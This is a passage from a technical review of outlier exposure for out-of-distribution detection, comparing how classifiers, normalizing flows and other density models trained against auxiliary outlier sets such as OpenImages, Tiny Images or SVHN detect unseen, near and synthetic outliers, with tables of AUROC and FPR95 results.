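The detectors in each pair agree on uniform noise and on little else. The likelihood and the likelihood ratio have different ideal scores, yet on all four image sets they are closer to each other than either is to the discriminator it should match. The architecture mattered more here than the quantity it was supposed to estimate. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that separating photographs from noise is too easy to teach a network much, since the discriminator's loss was almost zero within a few epochs. (Ren and colleagues had reported 93.1%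 for their ratio on SVHN. Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same code and settings but could not reproduce it.)

A large, varied outlier set reduces the disagreement but doesn't remove it. Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained several classifiers on CIFAR-10 with OpenImages, nearly nine million photographs, as the auxiliary set. The four detectors in the next table all have p(in|x), or an equivalent energy, as their ideal score. The *background class* is an extra class that a classifier is trained to assign to outliers. The table reports FPR95 with in-distribution data as the positive class, so lower is better.

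| Detector (all classifiers) | OpenImages test images | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy fine-tuning | 1.4% | 10.4% | 0.2% | 65.6% |
| Separate discriminator | 0.0% | 6.2% | 8.7% | 83.8% |
| Discriminator sharing a network with a classifier | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 77.5% |
| Background class | 0.1% | 2.4% | 1.0% | 72.0% |

All four are nearly perfect on new images from OpenImages, where training determines the score. On CIFAR-100 they differ by up to 18 points. The energy score is the best there, although it is the weakest on SVHN. The separate discriminator does worst on CIFAR-100 and CelebA, perhaps because it never has to learn to tell dogs from trucks.

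Flows also have difficulty with the difference because the ideal density falls to exactly zero in places, sometimes abruptly, while a flow with a Gaussian base gives every input some density and tends to learn smooth functions. Elsharkawy and Kahn found that a flow made only of standard coupling layers trained unstably for this reason. They added layers that can switch their own effect on and off, and layers that apply a quadratic function. They also stopped the total loss from falling below −50, to prevent the collapse that subtraction allows.

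## Does the penalty carry over to unseen kinds of outliers?

The clearest failure was in a density model. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP flow to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs and lower that of CelebA faces, then tested it on SVHN house numbers, which it had not seen in training. The flow separated photographs from faces but gave house numbers about the same likelihood as photographs. A second flow, trained against house numbers, rejected them but gave faces about the same likelihood as photographs. The researchers saw similar results with three greyscale datasets of clothing, handwritten digits and letters.

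The only evidence is histograms, without AUROC values, so it is hard to tell how much the penalty helped. It may have helped a little in the first case, since an ordinary RealNVP nearly always gives house numbers the higher likelihood. Making the likelihoods of the two datasets similar would be progress, but a detector that cannot tell them apart is still useless. The second case shows no clear benefit, because the likelihoods of faces and photographs already overlapped heavily without the penalty.

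In theory, the faces barely change the density that the flow should learn. Subtracting the outliers' log-likelihood leads towards the positive part of p − q, rescaled to total 1, where p is the density of CIFAR-10 and q is the density of CelebA. The two datasets hardly overlap, so q is close to zero wherever p is not, and the target is almost exactly p, as in ordinary training. That target already gives house numbers almost no density, but the flow fails to learn this because of its inductive bias. Training against faces can therefore help with house numbers only if it happens to change that bias in a useful way.

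A flow can reject faces without any such change. Each coupling layer predicts some pixels from others, and an image gets a high likelihood when those predictions are accurate. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ordinary flows predict pixels about equally well in familiar and unfamiliar images, partly because neighbouring pixels are similar in both. A penalized flow could learn to recognize faces and predict only their pixels badly, so it would still predict house numbers well. This is a plausible explanation rather than a finding, because the researchers visualized the coupling layers of ordinary flows, not penalized ones.

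### Broad and narrow outlier sets

Hendrycks and colleagues got much better transfer to unseen outliers from another density model, PixelCNN++, by fine-tuning it with 80 Million Tiny Images as the outlier data. Its AUROC on SVHN rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, but it remained weak on random two-valued noise and CIFAR-100.

The two experiments differ most obviously in the breadth of the auxiliary set. CelebA images all show a face in a similar position, so one cue is enough to identify them. The Tiny Images have no common subject, so a model trained to reject them all should be more likely to learn what is particular to CIFAR-10.

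However, the experiments also differ in model, loss and training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained for 100 epochs with a threshold that keeps lowering the likelihood of outliers until it is extremely small, while Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for two epochs with a small margin. The type of model is probably not the main reason the results differ, because Glow, another flow made of coupling layers, reached 84.2% on SVHN when Schirrmeister and colleagues trained it with the margin loss and Tiny Images.

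Schmier and colleagues tested breadth more directly by changing the auxiliary set while keeping the model and loss the same. Their in-distribution data were the deer images in CIFAR-10, and their flows modelled MoCo features instead of pixels. The auxiliary set ranged from only ImageNet photographs, through mixtures of the two, to only CIFAR-10 horse images. They measured AUROC on the eight remaining CIFAR-10 classes.

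When horses were the only auxiliary outliers, the AUROC of the contrastive flow, which is trained by subtraction, fell from 96.7% to 93%. The AUROC of the ratio of two separately trained flows fell from 96.5% to 75.6%. An ordinary flow trained on deer without any outliers did better than both, so for detecting other kinds of outlier, training with only horses was worse than training with no outliers.

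The second flow was trained only on horses, so the ratio for a truck is one tiny, unreliable density divided by another. In the histograms, the lowest outlier scores come from images of other classes, not deer.

The contrastive flow avoids that problem but has a milder one, which Schmier and colleagues attribute to deer and horses overlapping in the feature space. Where horses outnumber deer, p − q is negative, so deer that resemble horses get almost no density, and some can rank below birds or trucks.

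With ImageNet alone as the auxiliary set, the contrastive flow detected trucks almost perfectly (99.7%) but had an AUROC of only 70.5% on horses, the lowest for any pair of CIFAR-10 classes. Adding even a small share of horse images raised the AUROC on horses, which levelled off at about 95%. Performance on the other classes stayed nearly constant for reasonable mixtures, so a user who knows of one likely kind of outlier can add examples of it to a broad auxiliary set with little effect on the detection of other kinds.

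ImageNet contains images of every CIFAR-10 class, so the 96.7% does not measure performance on strictly unseen outliers. Those images include horses, but including them in such a broad set did not make horses easy to detect. The runs with horses alone are the better test of transfer. Schmier and colleagues repeated the experiment with Glow on raw pixels and saw a similar dependence on the mixture, although every method detected the other classes less well. Variety also mattered in Mantegazza and colleagues' work on a patrolling robot, where exposure helped with unexposed types of anomaly only after the flow had been trained on more than six types.

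### Error rates with OpenImages

A broad auxiliary set doesn't help equally with every kind of outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues show this for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with OpenImages as auxiliary outliers. The table gives FPR95, the share of outliers that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution data.

| Test outliers | Untreated classifier | Energy fine-tuning | Even-prediction penalty | Background class |
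|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 63.7% | 1.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| LSUN (classrooms) | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CelebA | 76.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| SVHN | 47.9% | 10.4% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| Tiny Images | 53.4% | 54.0% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.4% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 72.0% |

All three treatments nearly eliminate errors on the first three test sets and greatly reduce them on SVHN. But on CIFAR-100, the energy method accepts 65.6% of outliers, compared with 60.4% for the untreated classifier. The background class accepts even more, and only the even-prediction penalty of Hendrycks and colleagues helps. Averaging can hide this failure, since energy fine-tuning cuts the mean FPR95 from 53.0% to 18.6% across seven test sets, which include two kinds of noise but not OpenImages.

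The damage on CIFAR-100 is clearer in AUROC, which is 89.6% for the untreated classifier, 76.9% after energy fine-tuning and only 58.6% for a separately trained binary discriminator. Energy fine-tuning still hurts detection when the datasets are swapped, raising FPR95 from 80.6% to 92.8% with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the source of outliers. A discriminator that shares its network with a classifier has an AUROC of 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

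Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested larger images, training classifiers on nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet and using its remaining classes as auxiliary outliers. The even-prediction penalty reduced FPR95 from 73.2% to almost zero on cars and from 50.2% to 0.2% on aircraft, but only from 60.1% to 21.1% on flowers. ImageNet has many vehicle classes but very few flower classes, which may explain the smaller gain on flowers.

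### House numbers as the only training outliers

The same researchers also ran the narrow-set test with classifiers, using SVHN as the only auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-10. The next table again gives FPR95 with in-distribution data as the positive class. The untreated classifier comes from a different training run, so its error rates differ slightly from those above. The discriminator shares its network with a classifier.

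| Test outliers | Untreated classifier | Even-prediction penalty | Binary discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 48.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CelebA | 83.8% | 76.5% | 80.2% |
| OpenImages | 66.4% | 65.5% | 85.2% |
| Tiny Images | 60.5% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| LSUN (classrooms) | 52.7% | 54.3% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 60.6% | 77.0% |
| Smooth noise | 62.6% | 41.3% | 5.8% |
| Uniform noise | 75.7% | 92.0% | 100.0% |

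Both methods reject house numbers almost perfectly and still accept most faces, much like the flow that Kirichenko and colleagues trained against SVHN. Over the seven test sets other than SVHN, the mean FPR95 is 66.4% for the untreated classifier, 63.7% with the penalty and 73.0% for the discriminator. Training against a narrow outlier set therefore carries over poorly to unseen outliers in classifiers too, not only in flows or with likelihoods.

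The exception is smooth noise, which the discriminator detects well, perhaps because house numbers are also smooth. It accepts every image of uniform noise, where neighbouring pixels are unrelated. Bitterwolf and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to house numbers, and find little consistent benefit for outliers that lack similar features. They also trained a classifier with a background class on SVHN, which had more mixed results. It accepted 39.3% of Tiny Images, compared with 60.5% for the untreated model, but still accepted all of the uniform noise.

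### Why near outliers gain least

*Near outliers* resemble the in-distribution data in both content and style. CIFAR-100 images are near outliers for CIFAR-10 because both datasets are labelled subsets of Tiny Images, so their images are the same size and look similar. OpenImages photographs come from another source and are resized to 32 by 32 pixels by a different process. A network can therefore separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages partly by image quality, which does not help with CIFAR-100.

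Suppose a discriminator uses two independent cues. One is whether the content looks like a CIFAR-10 class, which is true of 90% of CIFAR-10 images and 30% of auxiliary outliers. The other is whether the image has CIFAR's fine texture, which is true of 99% of CIFAR-10 images. If the auxiliary outliers come from a different source, only 1% of them have that texture. If they come from the same source, 99% do. With equal numbers of both in training, the ideal discriminator gives these probabilities that an image is in-distribution:

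| Image | Outliers from a different source | Outliers from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar content, CIFAR texture | 99.7% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar content, CIFAR texture (near outlier) | 93% | 12.5% |
| Familiar content, other texture | 3% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar content, other texture | 0.1% | 12.5% |

When the training outliers come from a different source, texture is a much stronger cue than content. Familiar texture makes an image 99 times more likely to be in-distribution, while unfamiliar content makes it only seven times less likely. The discriminator therefore classifies the near outlier as in-distribution. It is still correct about its training data, where texture is the better evidence.

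Detection of near outliers can get worse because the penalty may also replace a score that suited them better. A classifier trained without the penalty flags an image when no class clearly fits it, which depends on the image's content. The energy loss and the background class instead train the network to distinguish CIFAR-10 from the auxiliary set. When Bitterwolf and colleagues scored images by the background-class network's highest ordinary-class probability instead of its background-class probability, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.0% to 55.2%. The network still had information about near outliers that the background-class probability alone did not capture well. This may also explain why the even-prediction penalty does better, since its score still depends on how clearly an image fits a class.

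The penalty's weight also matters. The following results are for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the even-prediction penalty on OpenImages, again reported as FPR95 with in-distribution data as the positive class.

| Weight λ | OpenImages | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untreated) | 63.7% | 60.4% |
| 0.1 | 12.6% | 48.4% |
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 53.1% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 54.1% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 56.0% |

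A light penalty brings the largest gain on CIFAR-100. Increasing the penalty keeps improving detection of auxiliary images but loses about two-thirds of the gain on the near outliers. Choosing λ by performance on held-out auxiliary outliers would therefore select λ = 2, the worst of the five penalized settings for CIFAR-100, although still better than no penalty. However, when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution data, raising λ from 0.1 to 2 lowers FPR95 on SVHN from 70.3% to 37.0%, while CIFAR-10 remains hard to detect at every setting.

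Detection is much better when the auxiliary and test outliers share a source. When Bitterwolf and colleagues evaluated CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with Tiny Images as auxiliary outliers, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 30.0% with energy fine-tuning and 26.1% with the even-prediction penalty. The comparison with OpenImages is not exact, because the training details also differ. The density models PixelCNN++ and Glow also improved on CIFAR-100 after training with Tiny Images, so their gains may overstate what an unrelated collection of photographs would achieve.

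Some near outliers may be hard to detect whatever the loss. In the deer experiment, AUROC reached only about 95% even when the auxiliary outliers were horses from the same dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimated a similar limit for classifiers trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of existing networks to separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of other classes. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet images, the linear classifier's AUROC was below 95%. This limit applies to fixed features, and training with outliers can change the features.

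Li and colleagues also show how similarity affects a classifier with an extra class for outliers. They trained it on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It recognized bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, as outliers, but it often failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Unseen outliers can therefore fall on the wrong side of the boundary when they resemble the in-distribution data more than they resemble the auxiliary outliers. Two outlier classes are a very narrow set, so this example is little evidence of how well OpenImages would work.

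### Ordinary inputs in a new style

The penalty can also spread to inputs that a user would want the model to handle. In the two-cue example, an image with familiar content and an unfamiliar texture has only a 3% probability of being in-distribution when the auxiliary outliers come from a different source. A photograph of a dog from a new camera could be such an image. In a *covariate shift* like this one, the appearance changes but the correct label stays the same, whereas a *semantic shift* introduces a class that the model was not trained on.

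Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, one in the usual way and one with the even-prediction penalty on a separate set of small photographs called TIN-597. Under covariate shifts, the penalty lowered accuracy by over 10% across their test datasets. It improved the detection of most new classes, but not of MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like the auxiliary photographs.

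Since accuracy fell, outlier exposure must have changed which class came first for many shifted images. If the penalty had only made predictions more even, the correct class could have stayed first and accuracy would not have changed. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the training objective, which trains the model to be uncertain on a large and varied set of inputs. Ordinary images in a new style may share features with that set.

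They also found a significant drop in accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but this does not happen in every experiment. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages as the auxiliary set, their classifiers had an accuracy of 95.2% without the penalty and 95.1% with it. The drop in accuracy on familiar inputs therefore seems to depend on the training set-up. These figures cover only images in CIFAR-10's own style, so the penalty could still reduce accuracy under covariate shift.

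These results are all for classifiers. A density model does not predict labels, so the corresponding error would be assigning an acceptable input a likelihood low enough to flag it. The experiments with PixelCNN++, Glow and RealNVP described so far measure these false alarms only on test images from the same collection as the training data, which may make a penalized density model look safer than it would be with a new camera or scanner.

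Whether such an alarm is an error depends on the application. An image from a new scanner comes from a different distribution, so a detector that flags it is working as defined. Li and colleagues argue that many users would rather have a model cope with mild changes, such as scans from another hospital, than just report them. A developer therefore needs to decide which changes are acceptable before choosing auxiliary outliers, and include them in the in-distribution test data.

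### Learning the dataset instead of the content

Both kinds of error can arise when a network learns how two datasets differ in style instead of content. Bitterwolf and colleagues saw an extreme case in 2022. When they resized the auxiliary images with a different interpolation method from the one used for the in-distribution images, the discriminator reached 100% accuracy on the training data but did not generalize to the test outliers. The resizing had left traces that identified the dataset regardless of what the images showed. A very low loss on auxiliary outliers can therefore be a warning sign, and anyone preparing such a set should process both collections the same way.

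Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* that classifiers trained with outlier exposure tend to overfit low-level differences between datasets and neglect content, and then perform poorly on outliers from new sources. They use this argument to motivate their method, so it is weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

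In 2025, Li and colleagues reported related measurements on networks that were not trained with outliers. They reduced the features of an ImageNet classifier to the 32 main directions of variation in ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD combined. A distance-based score then detected ImageNet-OOD better but textures and wildlife photographs considerably worse. The features that best distinguish one set of outliers therefore may not help detect another, even when a network has learned both kinds of features.

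One response is to make an image's source dataset a less reliable cue to whether it is an outlier. Peng and colleagues use an existing type of benchmark whose unlabelled auxiliary set includes some images of the in-distribution classes. Their method sorts the auxiliary images by the classifier's energy. It adds low-energy images to the in-distribution training data, uses high-energy images as outliers, and leaves out the uncertain ones in between. They report better detection than earlier methods on two such benchmarks.

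The two-cue example suggests which errors this can correct. Suppose half of the in-distribution training images come from the auxiliary source and the sorting makes no mistakes. The probability for familiar content in the other texture rises from 3% to 60%, so the model no longer rejects ordinary inputs for their style alone. The near outlier's probability falls only from 93% to 88%, because training still includes hardly any outliers with CIFAR's own texture.

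## Which outliers should be used, and can they be generated?

A varied collection of real images or text has usually worked better as an auxiliary set than a narrow or artificial one, and it doesn't have to be very large. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, so it is less certain how well this applies to density models.

### Variety and size

Hendrycks and colleagues exposed CIFAR-10 classifiers to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as auxiliary outliers. They measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, with outliers as the positive class. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers. Their tests had one outlier for every five in-distribution images, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%. The first and last rows of the table come from their paper's main experiment.

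| Auxiliary outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Ten CIFAR-100 classes already bring more than half of the gain from Tiny Images, and adding classes beyond 30 barely helps. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that diversity matters, not just size. The class counts alone don't prove this, because each class has 500 training images, so more classes normally means more images. Better evidence comes from their finding that 50,000 Tiny Images worked almost as well as a much larger sample. The full set of 100 CIFAR-100 classes also contains 50,000 images, but its results levelled off about five points lower, most likely because the images are less varied.

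How varied the outliers need to be also depends on the in-distribution data. Using CIFAR-10 as the auxiliary set hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier, although ten outlier classes had helped the CIFAR-10 classifier a great deal. Perhaps ten outlier classes are too few to cover the region around a hundred in-distribution classes.

Very small outlier sets can work in some settings. Vandermeulen, Franks and colleagues found in 2022 that a classifier trained to separate normal images from relatively few random photographs could beat the best earlier methods on an ImageNet anomaly benchmark. Training with a single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 79.3%. However, it is hard to choose that image without test outliers to try it on.

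### How close should the outliers be?

Auxiliary outliers don't have to resemble the test outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained an SVHN classifier with Tiny Images as the auxiliary outliers, its FPR95 on a collection of icons fell from 11.4% to 0.3%, with outliers as the positive class. For a classifier of film reviews, replacing Wikipedia text with books from Project Gutenberg raised the average AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

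Auxiliary outliers that resemble the test outliers make the task easier but don't guarantee success. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) reports results for classifiers exposed to corrupted CIFAR-10 images and tested on the same type of corruption at a different severity. The average AUROC was 98% for classifiers trained on mild corruption and tested on severe corruption, but 89% for those trained on severe and tested on mild. On the hardest type of corruption, the figures were 78% and 65%, respectively.

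Training on outliers that resemble the in-distribution data can improve detection more than training on less similar ones. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tested this on two CIFAR-100 classifiers, with Tiny ImageNet photographs as unseen outliers. Training on generated near outliers improved detection most, followed by CIFAR-10 and then SVHN.

The auxiliary data should also match the format of the in-distribution data. Hendrycks and colleagues found that, without preprocessing, a network could use easy cues to identify outlier text, which made it a weaker detector. For their character-level language model, which is a density model, they converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and removed any character that the Penn Treebank lacks. Otherwise the model could reduce its penalty by recognizing a capital letter, without learning anything about the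 writing, and that cue would be useless on lower-case text from another source. Resizing images differently can cause the same problem.

It is also unclear what the network should learn from close outliers. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lei, Ji and Liu, 2024) argues that outliers often contain weak versions of in-distribution features, such as car headlights that resemble a cat's eyes. The even-prediction penalty treats them as noise. The paper's alternative lets a classifier respond to these features, but more weakly than to a real cat.

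### Training on the hardest outliers

Most images in a large collection are easy to reject and soon contribute little to training. *ATOM*, a 2020 paper on classifiers, argues that most auxiliary outliers may not improve the decision boundary and some may harm it. *Hard-example mining* therefore uses the current network to score the outliers and gives more weight to those the network scores as most normal.

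Hendrycks and colleagues found that mining hard outliers improved detection of the hardest ones but slightly worsened it on inputs such as noise, which lack plausible local detail. They give no figures for either effect. The decline probably occurs because noise is easy to detect at first, so mining stops selecting anything like it, and later updates can then undo what the network learned about it. Keeping some randomly chosen outliers in each batch should reduce this risk.

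The margin loss for density models already performs a mild form of mining, because outliers that satisfy the margin stop contributing to the loss. The hardest outliers for a density model are the auxiliary images with the highest likelihood, which tend to be smooth and simple. Mining should therefore focus training on the likelihood reversal, and may do little to help the model detect cluttered photographs that resemble CIFAR-10 in content.

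### After 80 Million Tiny Images

80 Million Tiny Images, the auxiliary set used for many of these results, is no longer officially available. The Next Web (2020) reported that MIT had withdrawn it and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Its creators had collected the images automatically, using nouns from WordNet, and the categories included derogatory terms. They said manual inspection could not solve the problem because the images were too numerous and too small.

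Hendrycks and colleagues offer a replacement called 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset of the withdrawn collection with less than 0.4% as many images. They removed images with divisive metadata and those belonging to the classes in CIFAR, Places and LSUN. Their earlier result with 50,000 images suggests that the smaller size should matter little. Lei and colleagues use this set for their classifiers, while *ATOM* and *DOS* (2023) use ImageNet photographs at reduced resolution. Bitterwolf and colleagues use OpenImages.

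Removing whole classes also makes some tests stricter. Hendrycks and colleagues originally removed the CIFAR images themselves, but other photographs of the same kinds of object could remain. A detector tested on CIFAR-100 might therefore have trained on similar pictures from the same source.

Even a small overlap between the auxiliary data and the test outliers can noticeably raise a detector's score. Suppose 20% of the test outliers belong to classes in the auxiliary set, and the detector's AUROC is 99% on those and 70% on the rest. The overall AUROC is then 75.8%, almost six points higher than on the unseen classes alone.

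*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that if auxiliary and test outliers come from the same datasets, a model can memorize those datasets' signatures. In its benchmark, models train on far outliers when they are tested on near ones, and vice versa. The paper says ordinary outlier exposure permits some overlap, but from the beginning Hendrycks and colleagues defined the auxiliary and test outliers as disjoint.

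*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark mainly for classifiers, keeps the training, validation and test outliers strictly separate. It provides no auxiliary set for the full ImageNet-1K task because images that do not overlap with the test outliers are hard to find. Its authors also knew of no relevant method that had succeeded on that task by then by training on outliers.

An auxiliary set can share no images with the test outliers and still be unusually similar to them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compared 300K Random Images with YFCC-15M, another photograph collection, in classifier experiments. The features of the 300K images generally overlapped more with those of the test outliers, which the paper links to better detection. An auxiliary set can therefore do well partly because it resembles the benchmark's outliers, and a different set might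 work better in another application.

### Altering the training images

Some fields, such as medical imaging, have few suitable outside datasets. The easiest alternative is to alter the in-distribution images. Hendrycks and colleagues added noise to them, but the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that detectors trained on altered images can fail when another property of the outliers, such as their brightness, changes. They tested two detectors with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CelebA faces of varying brightness as outliers. One divides an image's likelihood under a variational autoencoder by its likelihood under a second one trained on altered images. The other, random network distillation (RND), which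 is neither a density model nor a classifier, trains a network to imitate one fixed random network on normal images and another on altered ones. It then measures how far the trained network's output for a test image is from the first random network's.

| Detector | Alteration in training | 0.2× brightness | 0.6× | Normal | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | Gaussian blur | 94.1% | 65.7% | 45.8% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
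| Likelihood ratio | Random noise | 1.0% | 20.5% | 33.3% | 72.1% | 87.0% |
| RND | Gaussian blur | 5.3% | 18.7% | 55.4% | 84.9% | 91.7% |
| RND | Random noise | 1.0% | 14.0% | 57.7% | 89.2% | 95.0% |

The figures are AUROCs. With blurred training images, the likelihood ratio detects very dark faces well but ranks nearly every very bright face as more normal than a photograph from CIFAR-10. With noisy training images, the pattern reverses. Choi and colleagues point out that blur and noise leave overall brightness almost unchanged, so training on them does not teach a detector to handle brightness sensibly. Neither detector adds a penalty to a density model's own loss, so this is only indirect evidence about outlier exposure. It is still a good reason to test on outliers that vary in several properties instead of relying on one standard test set.

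A wider range of alterations can work better. Wu and colleagues report that their classifier-based detector performs at least as well as the best existing methods when it uses many simple transformations of the training images as outliers. They regard the transformed images as lying between in-distribution data and true outliers, since a rotated dog is still a dog. For the same reason, training against rotated images could make the detector reject valid inputs if the camera might be tilted in use.

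### Sampling outliers from a generator

Generative models can produce outliers that are less obviously artificial than noise. In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed training a classifier alongside a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN learns to make images near the classifier's decision boundary, and the classifier learns to make low-confidence predictions on them. Hendrycks and colleagues ran this method with fixed settings, then fine-tuned the classifier on Tiny Images. Outliers are again the positive class for FPR95.

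| In-distribution data | Metric | No outliers | GAN samples | GAN samples, then Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 32.3% | 37.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 66.6% | 66.2% | 49.0% |

The GAN samples improved AUROC slightly but worsened FPR95 on CIFAR-10, while the real photographs helped much more. But these results are old, and today's generators produce far better and more varied images.

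*On Outlier Exposure with Generative Models* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2022) samples outliers from the low-density regions of an existing generator without modifying it. One of its outlier sets contains 50,000 images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-100. A GAN turns a random vector, normally drawn from a standard Gaussian, into an image. Drawing the vector from a much wider Gaussian gives the generator inputs that it almost never received in training. In 100 dimensions, for example, an ordinary vector lies about 10 units from the centre, while one drawn with a standard deviation of 50 lies about 500 units away.

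Kirchheim and Ortmeier report that their outliers work on several image and text datasets, including ImageNet. They describe the resulting models as more robust than models exposed to uniform noise, which is a weak baseline. *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, 2025) builds on this approach by shifting generated outliers along the gradient of a classifier's energy.

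Text-to-image models offer more control, because altering a prompt can produce an image just outside a class. *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) argues that the most useful prompts lie where the generator stops producing valid in-distribution images, and that earlier methods used crude heuristics to find this boundary. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses a language model to write outliers for text. Both approaches still depend on outside data, because large generators are trained on huge collections of real images or text.

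### Virtual outliers in feature space

A classifier can learn from outliers generated as internal features instead of complete images. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) fits a Gaussian to each class's internal features, samples outliers from its tails, and trains the classifier to separate their energies from those of real features. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) object that real features and anomalies may not follow such simple distributions. Some virtual outliers may overlap with normal data or fall in irrelevant regions.

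Their method instead finds directions in which the features of a class vary little. It starts at the class average and moves along one of these directions until the point is more unusual than 95% of held-out in-distribution features, but no more unusual than 99% of them. For example, if the variance along a direction is 0.04, and the 95% and 99% thresholds for squared distance divided by variance are 9 and 16, the outliers lie between √(9 × 0.04) = 0.6 and √(16 × 0.04) = 0.8 from the average. This avoids outliers that are trivially easy to detect and those that look like ordinary data. Karzanov and Detyniecki report better results than earlier methods on near outliers.

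*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) mixes the features of two images from different classes. In a fully trained classifier, the average features of each class tend to lie at equal distances from a common centre and spread out evenly around it. With ten classes, the midpoint between two averages is about two-thirds as far from the centre as the averages are. The method trains an additional output to recognize this shorter distance. Wang and colleagues report that it is competitive with outlier exposure on real images, without outside data.

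These methods take little compute and can produce outliers close to each class. But they rely on features that a classifier has learned from labels, so they don't transfer directly to a density model trained on unlabelled pixels.

### Steering a diffusion model towards low likelihood

Mukherjee, Milne and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative*, proposed a direct way to generate images with low likelihood. A diffusion model starts from noise and moves towards an image by following the gradient of the log-density. To sample from a less likely distribution q instead of the model's own density p, they scale that gradient:

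∇ log q(x) = (1 + c) ∇ log p(x)

In their practical version, c is a negative number whose effect grows towards the end of sampling. If c were constant throughout, q would be proportional to p raised to the power 1 + c. An exponent below 1 flattens the distribution, so unlikely images become more common. For CIFAR-10, lowering the average log-likelihood by 100 nats requires an exponent of about 0.94. The diffusion model does not have to be retrained.

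Mukherjee and colleagues tested target shifts of 50 to 250 nats on a model trained on CIFAR-10. The actual shifts were larger, from 71 to 342 nats, but increased steadily with the target. At moderate settings, the images still looked like ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Such samples may be useful for testing how a system handles rare cases, but Mukherjee and colleagues did not train an outlier detector on them.

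### When the likelihood is itself in doubt

Using low likelihood to find outliers is circular when the purpose is to repair a faulty likelihood. It selects only images that the model already rates as unlikely, but the errors to be fixed are outliers that the model wrongly rates as likely. Choi and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and found that its likelihood had an AUROC of 100% on noise, 8.1% on house numbers and 0.0% on handwritten digits, which means that practically every digit had a higher likelihood than every CIFAR-10 photograph. A search for unlikely images would therefore find noise but miss the digits.

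A more accurate density might not solve this. Zhang and colleagues note, in discussing the typicality argument, that a rule flagging only low-likelihood points misses any outliers in high-likelihood regions. The generated images can also be acceptable inputs. If a density model were trained against the 2026 diffusion samples with a margin of 1,024 nats, even an average shift of 342 nats would leave most of them inside the margin. The penalty would then teach the model to reject unusual but valid photographs and would not directly address house numbers.

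Mukherjee and colleagues define outliers by the model's own likelihood and check the results with the same likelihood, and they don't address this circularity. It matters less when the detector is a separate classifier, because the classifier's mistakes may differ from the generator's. Kirchheim and Ortmeier's GAN samples also avoid part of the problem, because they define rarity using a known Gaussian over the GAN's input vectors rather than a learned density over images. But a rare vector isn't guaranteed to produce a rare image.

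Ordinary training of an energy-based model makes the opposite choice, since its negatives are samples that the current model rates as likely.

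## Does the penalty repair the likelihood or hide its failure?

Outlier exposure can raise a density model's AUROC in two ways. The penalty may bring the model closer to the true density of the in-distribution data, in which case images unlike any auxiliary outlier should also get more sensible likelihoods. Or the likelihood may still depend mostly on smoothness, with a correction that applies only to images resembling the auxiliary set. For flows trained on pixels, the evidence is mostly indirect but leans towards the second explanation.

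### What an ordinary likelihood responds to

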